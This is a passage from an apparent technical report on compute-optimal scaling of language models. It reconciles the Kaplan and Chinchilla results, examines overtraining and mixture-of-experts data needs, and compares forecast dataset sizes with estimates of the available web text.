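- They trained models of between 70 million and 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of time. At 1,500 levels of compute, they then noted which model had the lowest loss.
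- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes on each. Small models got a lot of text and large ones got little. For each budget, loss plotted against model size forms a valley, and they fitted a parabola to find its lowest point.
- They fitted a formula for the loss to the results of all these runs and calculated the best balance from it.

| Estimate | Model size grows as | Text grows as |
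|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |
| Hoffmann, lowest loss at each level of compute | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Hoffmann, fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Hoffmann, loss formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" compares its recommendation with Kaplan's at 10²¹ FLOP. Kaplan's results called for a model of 4.68 billion parameters, and the paper's own results called for 2.86 billion. Of two models trained close to those sizes, the smaller finished with the lower loss.

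The larger test was Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's team trained with the same compute as Gopher. The three methods put the best size for that compute between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and the team chose 70 billion. Besides its lead on MMLU, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% on BIG-bench, a collection of varied language tasks, against Gopher's 54.4%. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large, but much weaker evidence for a ratio of exactly 20 tokens per parameter, because nobody trained models with the same compute at ratios of 10 or 40.

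### Deriving the rule

The loss formula has the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the unpredictability of text, and the other two terms are the penalties for limited model size and limited data. Before rounding, Hoffmann's fitted exponents were α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849.

With compute fixed at C = 6ND, a model that is 1% larger has to train on about 1% fewer tokens. The larger size cuts the size penalty by α percent, and the missing text raises the data penalty by β percent. The loss is lowest when the two changes cancel out:

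α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)),

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The two exponents add up to 1, as they must if N times D is to grow in step with C. In Hoffmann's fit α is larger than β, which means that the data penalty shrinks more slowly than the size penalty. Text therefore has to grow slightly faster than the model.

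Dividing D by N gives the best number of tokens per parameter:

D/N = (1/G²) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, the last exponent is zero and the ratio is the same at every level of compute. It then depends only on A, B and the shared exponent. The first two methods gave nearly equal growth for model and text, and at Gopher's compute they put the ratio at about 20. With D = 20N, compute is C = 6 × (D/20) × D, so

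D = √(20C/6).

For 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the estimate for GPT-4, the rule gives √(6.67 × 10²⁵) ≈ 8.2 × 10¹², or about 8 trillion tokens, for a model with about 410 billion parameters. For Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it gives 41 trillion tokens and 2 trillion parameters. These are recommended amounts, and neither developer has confirmed the amounts it used.

### Why the two studies disagreed

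Hoffmann's team suspected that the two teams' results differed because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a warm-up period and then lower it gradually until the end of the run. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so the losses they recorded partway through were higher than the final loss of a run planned to end there.

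Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found that it accounts for very little. They reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and then corrected one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs in all. On RefinedWeb, a large set of web text, the results were:

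| Set-up | Model size grows as | Best tokens per parameter, over the range of compute tested |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | C^0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also counting the compute of the output layer | C^0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | C^0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | C^0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Training settings tuned for each model size, without decay | C^0.497 | 14 to 16 |

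(Kaplan's own uncorrected exponent was 0.88. The published 0.73 includes an adjustment for batch size.)

The output layer turns the model's internal values into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% in the larger models tested and by about 90% in the smallest. Kaplan's warm-up also lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the best training run for some of the small models, so those models had to use extra text to get past it. Both errors made small models seem to need more text than they did, so the amount of text needed appeared to grow more slowly with compute than it does.

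Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to Kaplan's team leaving embeddings, the parameters that represent each token in the vocabulary, out of their parameter counts. In Hoffmann's family of models, embeddings make up about half of a 20-million-parameter model but less than 5% of a billion-parameter one. Pearce and Song took Hoffmann's loss formula, left out the embeddings and simulated models in Kaplan's size range. Model size then appeared to grow as C^0.74 to C^0.78. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

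The two papers disagree about how much the counting matters. In Porian's sequence it accounts for 0.13 of a total drop of 0.34. But both papers trace Kaplan's result to errors that matter mainly in small models, and end up with an exponent close to 0.5. Kaplan's exponent can therefore be set aside when forecasting very large runs.

### The mistake in the loss formula

The estimates from Hoffmann's third method differ from those of the other two by more than the exponents suggest. For a model with 67 billion parameters, the third method estimated that 4.1 trillion training tokens were needed, or about 61 per parameter, while the fixed-budget method estimated 1.7 trillion, or about 25 per parameter. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

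Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading the model size and compute from each point's position and the loss from its colour. They then fitted the same formula again:

| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
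| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Model size grows as | C^0.46 | C^0.51 |
| Best tokens per parameter at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 80 | 17 |
| Best token count at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 16 trillion | 7.5 trillion |

(The last two rows are calculated from the constants.) The refit agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods and with the ratio used for Chinchilla. One of the original researchers confirmed that, in the original fit, the program had used the average error per run instead of the sum, which made the numbers so small that it stopped before reaching the best fit.

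The same fault made the original result look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs, and their own range is about 50 times as wide. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data again with a different method and also found a wider range, more than 40 times the width of the original, with a central value of 0.50.

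The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Anyone who uses the rounded formula, the one most often quoted, will overestimate the value of more text.

The fixed-budget method may have smaller problems of its own. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, argue that fitting parabolas introduces systematic errors, partly because a parabola is symmetrical and the real loss curve may not be. The estimate can also shift if the model sizes tested are not centred on the best one, and in some cases that error grows with compute.

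### How far the estimates diverge by 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Small differences between exponents matter when compute grows 200,000-fold. The next table starts every estimate at 1.8 trillion tokens for 10²⁴ FLOP, or 20 tokens per parameter, and extrapolates to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP using each published exponent.

| Exponent from | Text grows as | Tokens at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.27 | 49 trillion | 0.07 |
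| Besiroglu and colleagues | C^0.487 | 700 trillion | 15 |
| Hoffmann, lowest loss at each level of compute | C^0.50 | 820 trillion | 20 |
| Hoffmann, fixed budgets | C^0.51 | 920 trillion | 26 |
| Hoffmann, loss formula | C^0.54 | 1,330 trillion | 53 |

Without Kaplan's exponent, the estimates differ by a factor of 1.9. Also leaving out Hoffmann's faulty third method reduces that to 1.3. The statistical uncertainty in a single estimate is about as large. For example, the 80% range for Besiroglu's exponent corresponds to 530 to 930 trillion tokens.

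The estimates differ more when each loss formula uses its own constants throughout instead of sharing a starting point. At 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the original fit then calls for 2,400 trillion tokens and the refit for 670 trillion. A forecaster who used the original constants would overestimate the need for text 3.7-fold because the program that fitted them stopped too early.

All these figures also assume that the growth rates stay constant well beyond the range of the experiments. But when Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results separately for low, middle and high compute, the slopes differed. They took this as a hint that the best models at very large budgets may be smaller than their rule implies, and so need more text. The refit suggests a slight trend in the other direction, with the best ratio falling from 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP to 13 at 2 × 10²⁹.

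### Does the best ratio stay the same?

More recent work mostly supports a ratio that changes little with compute, but its level depends on how developers train. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper differed by as much as 15% from those implied by the model descriptions. They repeated the analysis with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. The estimated ratio fell by 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for every tenfold increase in compute, but the data were too uncertain to establish that it fell at all.

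They also introduced deliberate errors to see what would change the result. Overstating every model's size by the same percentage changes the level of the ratio but not its trend. Adding the same number of parameters to every model's count changes the trend, because the addition is proportionally much larger for small models. Kaplan made roughly this kind of error by leaving out the embeddings.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that α and β are both about one third. If so, the best ratio of text to model size is constant and equal to (B/A)³, so a 10% increase in B alone raises it by a third. This sensitivity to A and B could explain why different teams agree that text and model size should grow together but report different ratios.

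The quality of the text may affect the best ratio of tokens to parameters. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that better text calls for fewer tokens per parameter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared several ways of selecting text from two large web collections. The best ratio was about 10 to 12 in each case, lower than Hoffmann's, with no clear trend as compute increased. The selection method made no measurable difference to the ratio.

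The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) puts it at 9.6 for Adam, long the usual choice, and 7.4 for the newer Muon. A model trained with Muon learns more from each token, so it needs fewer. Careful tuning of the training settings has the same effect, which may partly explain why recent ratios tend to be below 20.

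It is less clear whether a better optimiser also changes how fast the need for text grows with compute. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes conflicting results. One team found that Muon matched AdamW, a variant of Adam, with 52% of the compute at large scale. Another found that the advantage of such optimisers shrank to about 1.1-fold in models with 1.2 billion parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fitted the loss formula separately for AdamW and Muon. Its constants imply that the best amount of text grows as C^0.36 with AdamW and C^0.47 with Muon, a fourfold difference after a 200,000-fold increase in compute. These fits rest on small models, so I would not put much weight on them here.

 

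Some of the variation also comes from measuring data in tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) varied how much text each token holds and found that the best number of bytes per parameter hardly changed. If a developer's tokens each hold 25% more text, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter becomes 16 for the same amount of text. The training task also matters. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token, need two to five times as many tokens as ordinary models of the same size.

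The most serious challenge concerns the formula itself. Because it adds the two penalties, extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, examined hundreds of training runs and found that this isn't true. Increasing both model size and text lowers the loss by more than the two separate effects combined. They therefore raise the sum of the penalties to a power k, which they estimate from the data:

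L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

With k = 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. The new version was more accurate mainly for models with far too much or far too little text. It cut the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7% for the largest runs in their own experiments, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on an older set of runs. When they fitted both formulas to the same data, the best ratios differed by up to a factor of 100 at frontier compute, and the new formula matched the measured ratios better. The older formula can evidently be badly wrong when extrapolated, even if it fits most runs well.

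Developers of open models provide a few checks at larger scale. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes a series of models whose largest run used 10²³ FLOP to train 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, or 24 tokens per parameter. Marin predicted that run's final loss to within 0.2% from runs that used 300 times less compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, the estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. Many developers deliberately use far more tokens per parameter, and the median for ordinary models of 10 to 100 billion parameters is 210, according to *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026).

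### What it costs to miss the best ratio

Near the optimum, the loss changes very little with the ratio. The refitted formula shows how little. If a developer multiplies the best ratio by r and keeps compute the same, the part of the loss above E is multiplied by

0.513 × r^0.174 + 0.487 × r^(−0.183).

At the best ratio, this part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.178), so any increase can be converted into the extra compute needed to make up for it:

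| Ratio compared with the best | Tokens used at the same compute | Extra compute needed to reach the best loss |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.32× | 59% |
| One quarter | 0.5× | 19% |
| One half | 0.71× | 4% |
| Double | 1.4× | 4% |
| Four times | 2× | 18% |
| Ten times | 3.2× | 58% |
| A hundred times | 10× | 440% |

These percentages are the same for any amount of compute. Gopher, with about one token per parameter, was so far from the optimum that, by this formula, a balanced run could have matched its loss with half the compute. But a developer who uses 20 tokens per parameter when the best ratio is 7.4 wastes only about 9%.

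The best ratio is also hard to measure because loss changes little near the optimum. At 10²⁰ FLOP, doubling the ratio raises the loss by only about 0.006, and Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses from the chart only to a precision of 0.01. Estimates between 7 and 24 therefore conflict less than they seem to, and small differences in method could explain much of the spread.

The spread in ratios affects a forecast of data more than it affects the loss, but the effect is dampened because the number of tokens needed at a given compute grows with the square root of the ratio. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ratios of 7.4 and 24 tokens per parameter call for 5 trillion and 9 trillion tokens. At 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, they call for about 500 trillion and 890 trillion. A developer who is short of text can also go below the best ratio. Halving the ratio reduces the text needed by 29%, with a penalty equivalent to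 needing 4% more compute. Cutting it to a tenth reduces the text needed by 68%, but the penalty is equivalent to needing 59% more compute.

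## Why do developers often train on more data than the compute-optimal amount?

The compute-optimal rule minimises the compute used to train a model, but doesn't account for the compute used to run it afterwards. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a model half the size needs half as much compute per token. A developer who expects many users can save compute overall by training a smaller model on more text until it performs as well as the larger one. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on nearly a hundred times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter.

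### The cheapest model over its lifetime

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how far this trade should go. Hoffmann and colleagues had fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana's team fixed the loss and looked for the model size N and number of training tokens D with the lowest total compute:

6 × N × D + 2 × N × U,

where U is the number of tokens, input and output, that the model will process for its users. With the loss formula from the previous section, total compute is lowest when

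α × A/N^α = (1 + U/(3D)) × β × B/D^β.

If nobody uses the model, U is zero and the equation reduces to the ordinary training rule. As use increases, the size penalty must grow relative to the data penalty, which means training a smaller model on more text. The equation has no closed-form solution for N and D, so Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically.

In one of their cases, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects 2 trillion tokens of use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model instead saves 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17% of the total. Working back from that saving gives roughly these figures:

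| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 600 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10²² | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Compute for serving users (FLOP) | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total (FLOP) | 1.0 × 10²³ | 8.3 × 10²² |

The smaller model takes about 15% more compute to train and 46% less to run. Near the compute-optimal point, shrinking the model slightly adds almost nothing to training compute, while the compute needed to run it falls in proportion to its size, so even modest use makes the best model size smaller.

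These results use Hoffmann's original constants, which overstate how much text a model needs. The constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues strengthen the case for training a smaller model on more data. With them, the 13-billion-parameter model needs only about 260 billion tokens, so serving makes up more of the total. The best replacement then has about 6 billion parameters, is trained on about 760 billion tokens, and saves 29%.

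The amount of use needed to justify a smaller model depends on the quality the developer wants. If a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model and expects 100 billion tokens of use, the best choice is a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 18% more text. For the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the text, which saves 28% of total compute.

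Training a smaller model on more data can save a larger share of money than of compute. Models generate output one token at a time, so chips sit idle most of the time while data arrives from memory. Sardana and colleagues assumed 50% utilisation in training and 1% in generation. With those assumptions, for the quality of a 70-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion tokens of use, the model that is compute-optimal for training alone needs only 1.3% more compute across training and use than the most efficient model, but costs 36% more than the cheapest.

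The method requires the developer to guess demand before training starts. It also assumes that two models with the same loss will get the same amount of use, although the smaller one will usually answer faster and may be used more.

### Overtraining by a factor of k

Suppose a developer trains on k times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Then D = 20kN, or N = D/(20k), and putting this into C = 6ND gives

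D = √(20kC/6).

If a developer multiplies the ratio of training text to model size by k while keeping training compute fixed, the text grows by a factor of √k and the model shrinks by the same factor. If the developer keeps the model's quality fixed instead, training compute rises, so the text grows by more than √k.

Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, so k was about 94. The run took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the 20:1 rule, the optimal use of that compute would be to train a model with 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on the same amount of text, so its k was about 11, close to Epoch AI's figure of tenfold overtraining.

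According to the refitted formula, a balanced model could have matched the 8-billion-parameter model's loss with about a fifth of the training compute. But it would have had about 34 billion parameters and needed over four times as much compute for each token of use. The smaller model's savings in use make up for Meta's extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens.

The formula also gives a simple relation between use and the best k. If s is the compute spent on serving a model divided by the compute spent on training it, the cheapest choice is

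k = (1 + s)^(2/(α+β)) ≈ (1 + s)^2.8.

So k should be about 7 if serving takes as much compute as training, 22 if it takes twice as much and 91 if it takes four times as much. Epoch AI instead used a simple model of a developer's revenue and costs, and found that overtraining by up to 100 times might maximise profit. The result depends on how strongly demand rises with an AI model's performance.

In 2025, OpenAI used perhaps ten times as much compute to serve models as it used for final training runs, which would put k above 800. That value is unreliable because it implies over 800 times the usual ratio, or more than 16,000 tokens per parameter, and the experiments behind the loss formula hardly went beyond 100.

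Sardana and colleagues tested part of that range by training 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They trained the smallest models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others on at most 1,000. Loss kept falling in every case, but more slowly than predicted by formulas fitted only to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters, and no version of the formula fitted the smallest models' longest runs well. The best k at heavy use is therefore probably lower than the calculation above suggests.

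### Recent open models

The next table compares Llama 3 with some open models from 2025 and 2026. *Slowdown After 2028* reports the token counts that the developers of Qwen3 and Llama 4 Scout disclosed. For mixture-of-experts models, the table gives the ratio for both active and total parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
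|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 109 billion | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 2,350 | 370 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 1,640 | 150 |
| Ling-mini-beta (2025) | 17.5 billion | 0.85 billion | 1 trillion | 1,180 | 57 |
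| Trinity Large (2026) | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,310 | 43 |

Llama 4 Scout's developer trained it with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on nearly 11 times as much text as the 20:1 rule gives for that compute. Trinity Large's ratio of training tokens to parameters is 65 times the rule's if only active parameters are counted, but only about twice the rule's if all parameters are counted. The rule comes from dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, so it doesn't establish which count to use for models that activate only some of them.

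### Why mixture-of-experts models complicate the rule

In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Training compute depends only on the active parameters, but what the model can learn also depends on the experts not used for a given token, because they are trained on other tokens.

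In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Ling-mini-beta, which has 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta did about as well with less than a seventh of the compute.

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of inactive experts from zero to 98% at compute budgets of 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. At every budget, sparser models (those with a larger inactive share) reached a lower loss. The best sparse model had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so each token took less compute and the model could train on more tokens within the same budget.

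This evidence favors the sparsest possible model only if compute is measured by counting operations, which leaves out the time spent moving data between chips. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, also found that loss kept falling up to the sparsest models they tested, with about 98% of parameters inactive. But they estimated that on a cluster of 512 chips, the sparsest model would take 1.7 times as long to train per useful FLOP as the densest. On a smaller cluster with a five-day limit, the best model was less sparse than the one chosen by operation count. Hardware therefore limits how sparse a model should be, which reduces some of the extra demand for text that sparsity creates.

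### Do sparse models need several times more text?

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov used the results of Abnar's team to forecast how much data sparse models would need. He read from one of their charts that the best number of tokens per active parameter is about three times that of a dense model when one expert in 8 is active, and six times when one in 32 is. Meta had found a best ratio of about 40 for the dense Llama 3.1 405B, so he suggested that 240 might be right for a very sparse model. A run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then need √(240 × 4 × 10²⁷/6), or 400 trillion tokens.

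Three other sets of experiments let us check this, including one in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) that trained over 280 models. The table shows how many times more tokens per active parameter a sparse model needs than a dense one, calculated from each team's published optima or fitted formula. The last row instead compares the sparse model with one that has half its parameters active.

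| Experiments | Active share | At 10²⁰ FLOP | At 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 1 expert in 8 | 3.0× | 1.7× |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 1 expert in 32 | 6.5× | 2.4× |
| Tian and colleagues | 7.8% of experts | 2.4× | 3.2× |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 3% of parameters | 5.0× | 5.2× |

All of them support Nesov's claim that sparser models need more tokens per active parameter. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the results of Ludziejewski's team match Nesov's factors of three and six almost exactly.

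As compute grows, the factor shrinks in the first study, grows in the second and hardly changes in the third. At 10²² FLOP, the first study's formula gives an optimal dense model with 18.8 billion parameters, but the largest model the team trained had 2.7 billion active parameters. Extended to 10²⁴ FLOP, the formula implies that sparse models need less text than dense ones, which is hard to believe. Tian's team fitted its rule to runs of at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and extending it to 4 × 10²⁷ gives a factor of about 7.5. Sarkar's team could determine several of its constants only in combination, so its factor is uncertain too.

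Theory gives some support to a constant factor. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) concludes that text and active parameters should grow together, and that extra experts mainly change the constants in the scaling law rather than its exponents. The factor could still rise if developers make their models sparser. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments at Tencent, found that the best share of active parameters falls as the total number of parameters grows.

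For planning, it seems reasonable to assume that a sparse model needs two to six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense one. At fixed compute, the amount of data grows with the square root of that factor, so the sparse model needs about 1.4 to 2.5 times as much text. Nesov's total of 400 trillion tokens is possible but near the top of the range, partly because it starts from a ratio of 40 tokens per parameter, which is higher than most recent estimates for dense models. With a starting ratio of 20 and the lowest factor that Ludziejewski and colleagues give for one expert in 32, the same run would need about 180 trillion tokens.

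Limited memory can increase the demand for training data further. A sparse model takes more memory than a dense one with the same number of active parameters, so a developer with a fixed amount of memory may compare models with the same total size. Ludziejewski and colleagues' rule of thumb for this case is that a model with n experts, for n up to eight, outperforms a dense model if it is trained on n times as much text. For example, a four-expert model trained on 32 billion tokens outperforms a dense model trained on 8 billion tokens when both have 1.1 billion total parameters.

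### What lowers the amount of text

The case for overtraining assumes that more text is available. Sardana and colleagues make this assumption explicit by describing a developer with plenty of data but limited compute. When text is scarce, the developer has a reason to make k smaller than 1, which Epoch AI calls undertraining. With k at one quarter, the same compute trains a model twice as large on half the text, but the model then takes twice as much compute per token to use. A company with many users and little new text has to weigh the compute it would save by running a smaller model against the extra text needed to train one.

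Undertraining also has a limit, because enlarging the model doesn't reduce the loss caused by limited data. Epoch AI estimates that the total gain is at most equivalent to increasing compute about 100-fold in compute-optimal training. The refitted loss formula gives a similar limit of nearly 60-fold, which only an infinitely large model would reach.

Scarce text may also make very sparse models less attractive. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that performance on reasoning tasks peaked near 20 tokens per parameter and fell at lower ratios. More parameters improved performance on tasks that depend on memorised facts. Denser models kept more of their reasoning ability when text was limited, while sparser ones did better when it was plentiful, a difference that loss alone would not have shown.

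DeepSeek's results for dense models suggest that better text can reduce the number of tokens needed. Conversely, Nesov expects the best ratio of tokens to parameters to rise as datasets grow, because developers have to include lower-quality text.

Distillation is another way to get a small, cheap model. The developer first trains a large model, then trains a small one to match the large model's probabilities for every possible next token. In ordinary training, the small model learns only from the token that actually came next, so distillation gives it more information per token and can reduce the text it needs. The large model still needs its own training text, so distillation saves the most when one large model is used to train several small ones.

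## How much data would the forecast compute need, and does that much exist?

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, would need about 816 trillion tokens under the 20:1 rule. That is roughly twice the best estimate of all the usable public text that people have written. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known comparison of the data needed with the data available. The 2024 version, used here, has a much higher estimate of the supply and concludes that a single run will use all the usable public text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

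### What each compute forecast calls for

Applied to the estimates and forecasts from earlier sections, the 20:1 rule, D = √(20C/6), gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the figure | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ | Estimate for GPT-4 | 8 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Estimate for Grok 4 | 41 trillion |
| 4.7 × 10²⁸ | Median for 2030 in the projection by Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla | 395 trillion |
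| 2 × 10²⁹ | Epoch AI's estimate of what is feasible by 2030 | 816 trillion |
| 2.6 × 10²⁹ | Fourfold yearly growth from Grok 4 to the start of 2030 | 930 trillion |
| 7 × 10²⁹ | Fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 to the start of 2030 | 1,530 trillion |

Because the data needed grows with the square root of compute, forecasts of data differ much less than forecasts of compute. The last row has 15 times as much compute as the third but needs only four times as much text. If compute grows fourfold a year, the amount of text needed doubles each year. If compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of new AI chip capacity in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the amount of text needed grows about 1.6-fold.

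### Two projections of dataset size

Villalobos and colleagues projected future datasets in two ways. The simpler one ignores compute. They took about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 and fitted a line to the logarithm of dataset size over time. Datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.0. The largest datasets of 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, so the projection is

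D(y) = 10 trillion × 2.4^(y − 2024),

which comes to about 1,900 trillion tokens in 2030. The developers of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra had not disclosed their datasets, but the 20:1 rule gives about 13 trillion tokens for models of that size, so the starting point seems reasonable.

Under the 20:1 rule, compute must grow 2.4² ≈ 5.8-fold a year for datasets to grow 2.4-fold, but Epoch AI measured compute growth of four- to fivefold. Datasets grew faster than the rule implies because developers also raised the number of tokens per parameter, from fewer than two in GPT-3 to well over 20 in many later models. Extending the dataset trend to 2030 assumes that developers will keep raising this ratio or that compute will grow faster.

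The other projection starts from compute. Villalobos and colleagues put the forecast by Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla into D = √(20C/6). The published medians of that forecast imply:

| Year | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens | Yearly growth in tokens since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 16 trillion | |
| 2030 | 4.7 × 10²⁸ | 395 trillion | 1.9× |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10³² | 30,000 trillion | 1.5× |
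| 2050 | 1.8 × 10³⁵ | 780,000 trillion | 1.4× |

In that forecast, dataset growth slows after about 2030 because compute growth gradually returns to the pace of Moore's law. If compute doubles every 20 months, the text needed to use it efficiently doubles only every 40 months.

Villalobos and colleagues describe the two projections as closely matched until around 2030. With the round figures above, however, they differ almost fivefold by that year. The team gave each projection half the weight:

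F(D) = ½ × F_historical(D) + ½ × F_compute(D),

where F(D) is the probability that the largest dataset in a given year is no larger than D. Suppose that the historical projection gives a 20% chance that datasets will still be below 400 trillion tokens in some year, and the compute-based projection gives 60%. The mixture then gives 40%. Averaging probabilities in this way keeps the full spread of both projections, whereas averaging the two sizes would hide how much they disagree.

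### How much text there is

The main supply estimate covers the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. Google doesn't publish a reliable count of the pages it indexes, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred it from word frequencies. If a word appears on 1% of pages in a large sample of the web and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index should contain about 250 billion pages. They repeated this with 100 words and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

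An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. This gives

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Their own median differs, at 510 trillion, because they simulated a range of values for each input and the ranges are lopsided. The page count is the weakest input. Google reports about twice as many results through its API as on its ordinary search page, and the team used the larger numbers. They also assumed their sample had the same mix of languages as the web. About 45% of the sample's pages are in English, but another organisation estimates the English share of the web at 20%, which would raise the total 2.25-fold.

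They also estimated how much text is in Common Crawl and on the whole web. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that most open training datasets start from, had about 250 billion pages in 2024 but only 75 billion distinct addresses. At the same page length, those hold about 130 trillion tokens. For the whole web, including closed platforms, they used platform statistics to estimate that users uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They assumed that the average user writes the same amount every year, so they scaled the 2024 figure by the number of internet users in each year and added up the years.

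| Stock | Median (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |

Google's index doesn't seem to have grown over the previous decade, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear, or because Google keeps the index at a fixed size. Villalobos and colleagues settled on growth of 0% to 10% a year for the indexed web, so new writing adds little while datasets are doubling.

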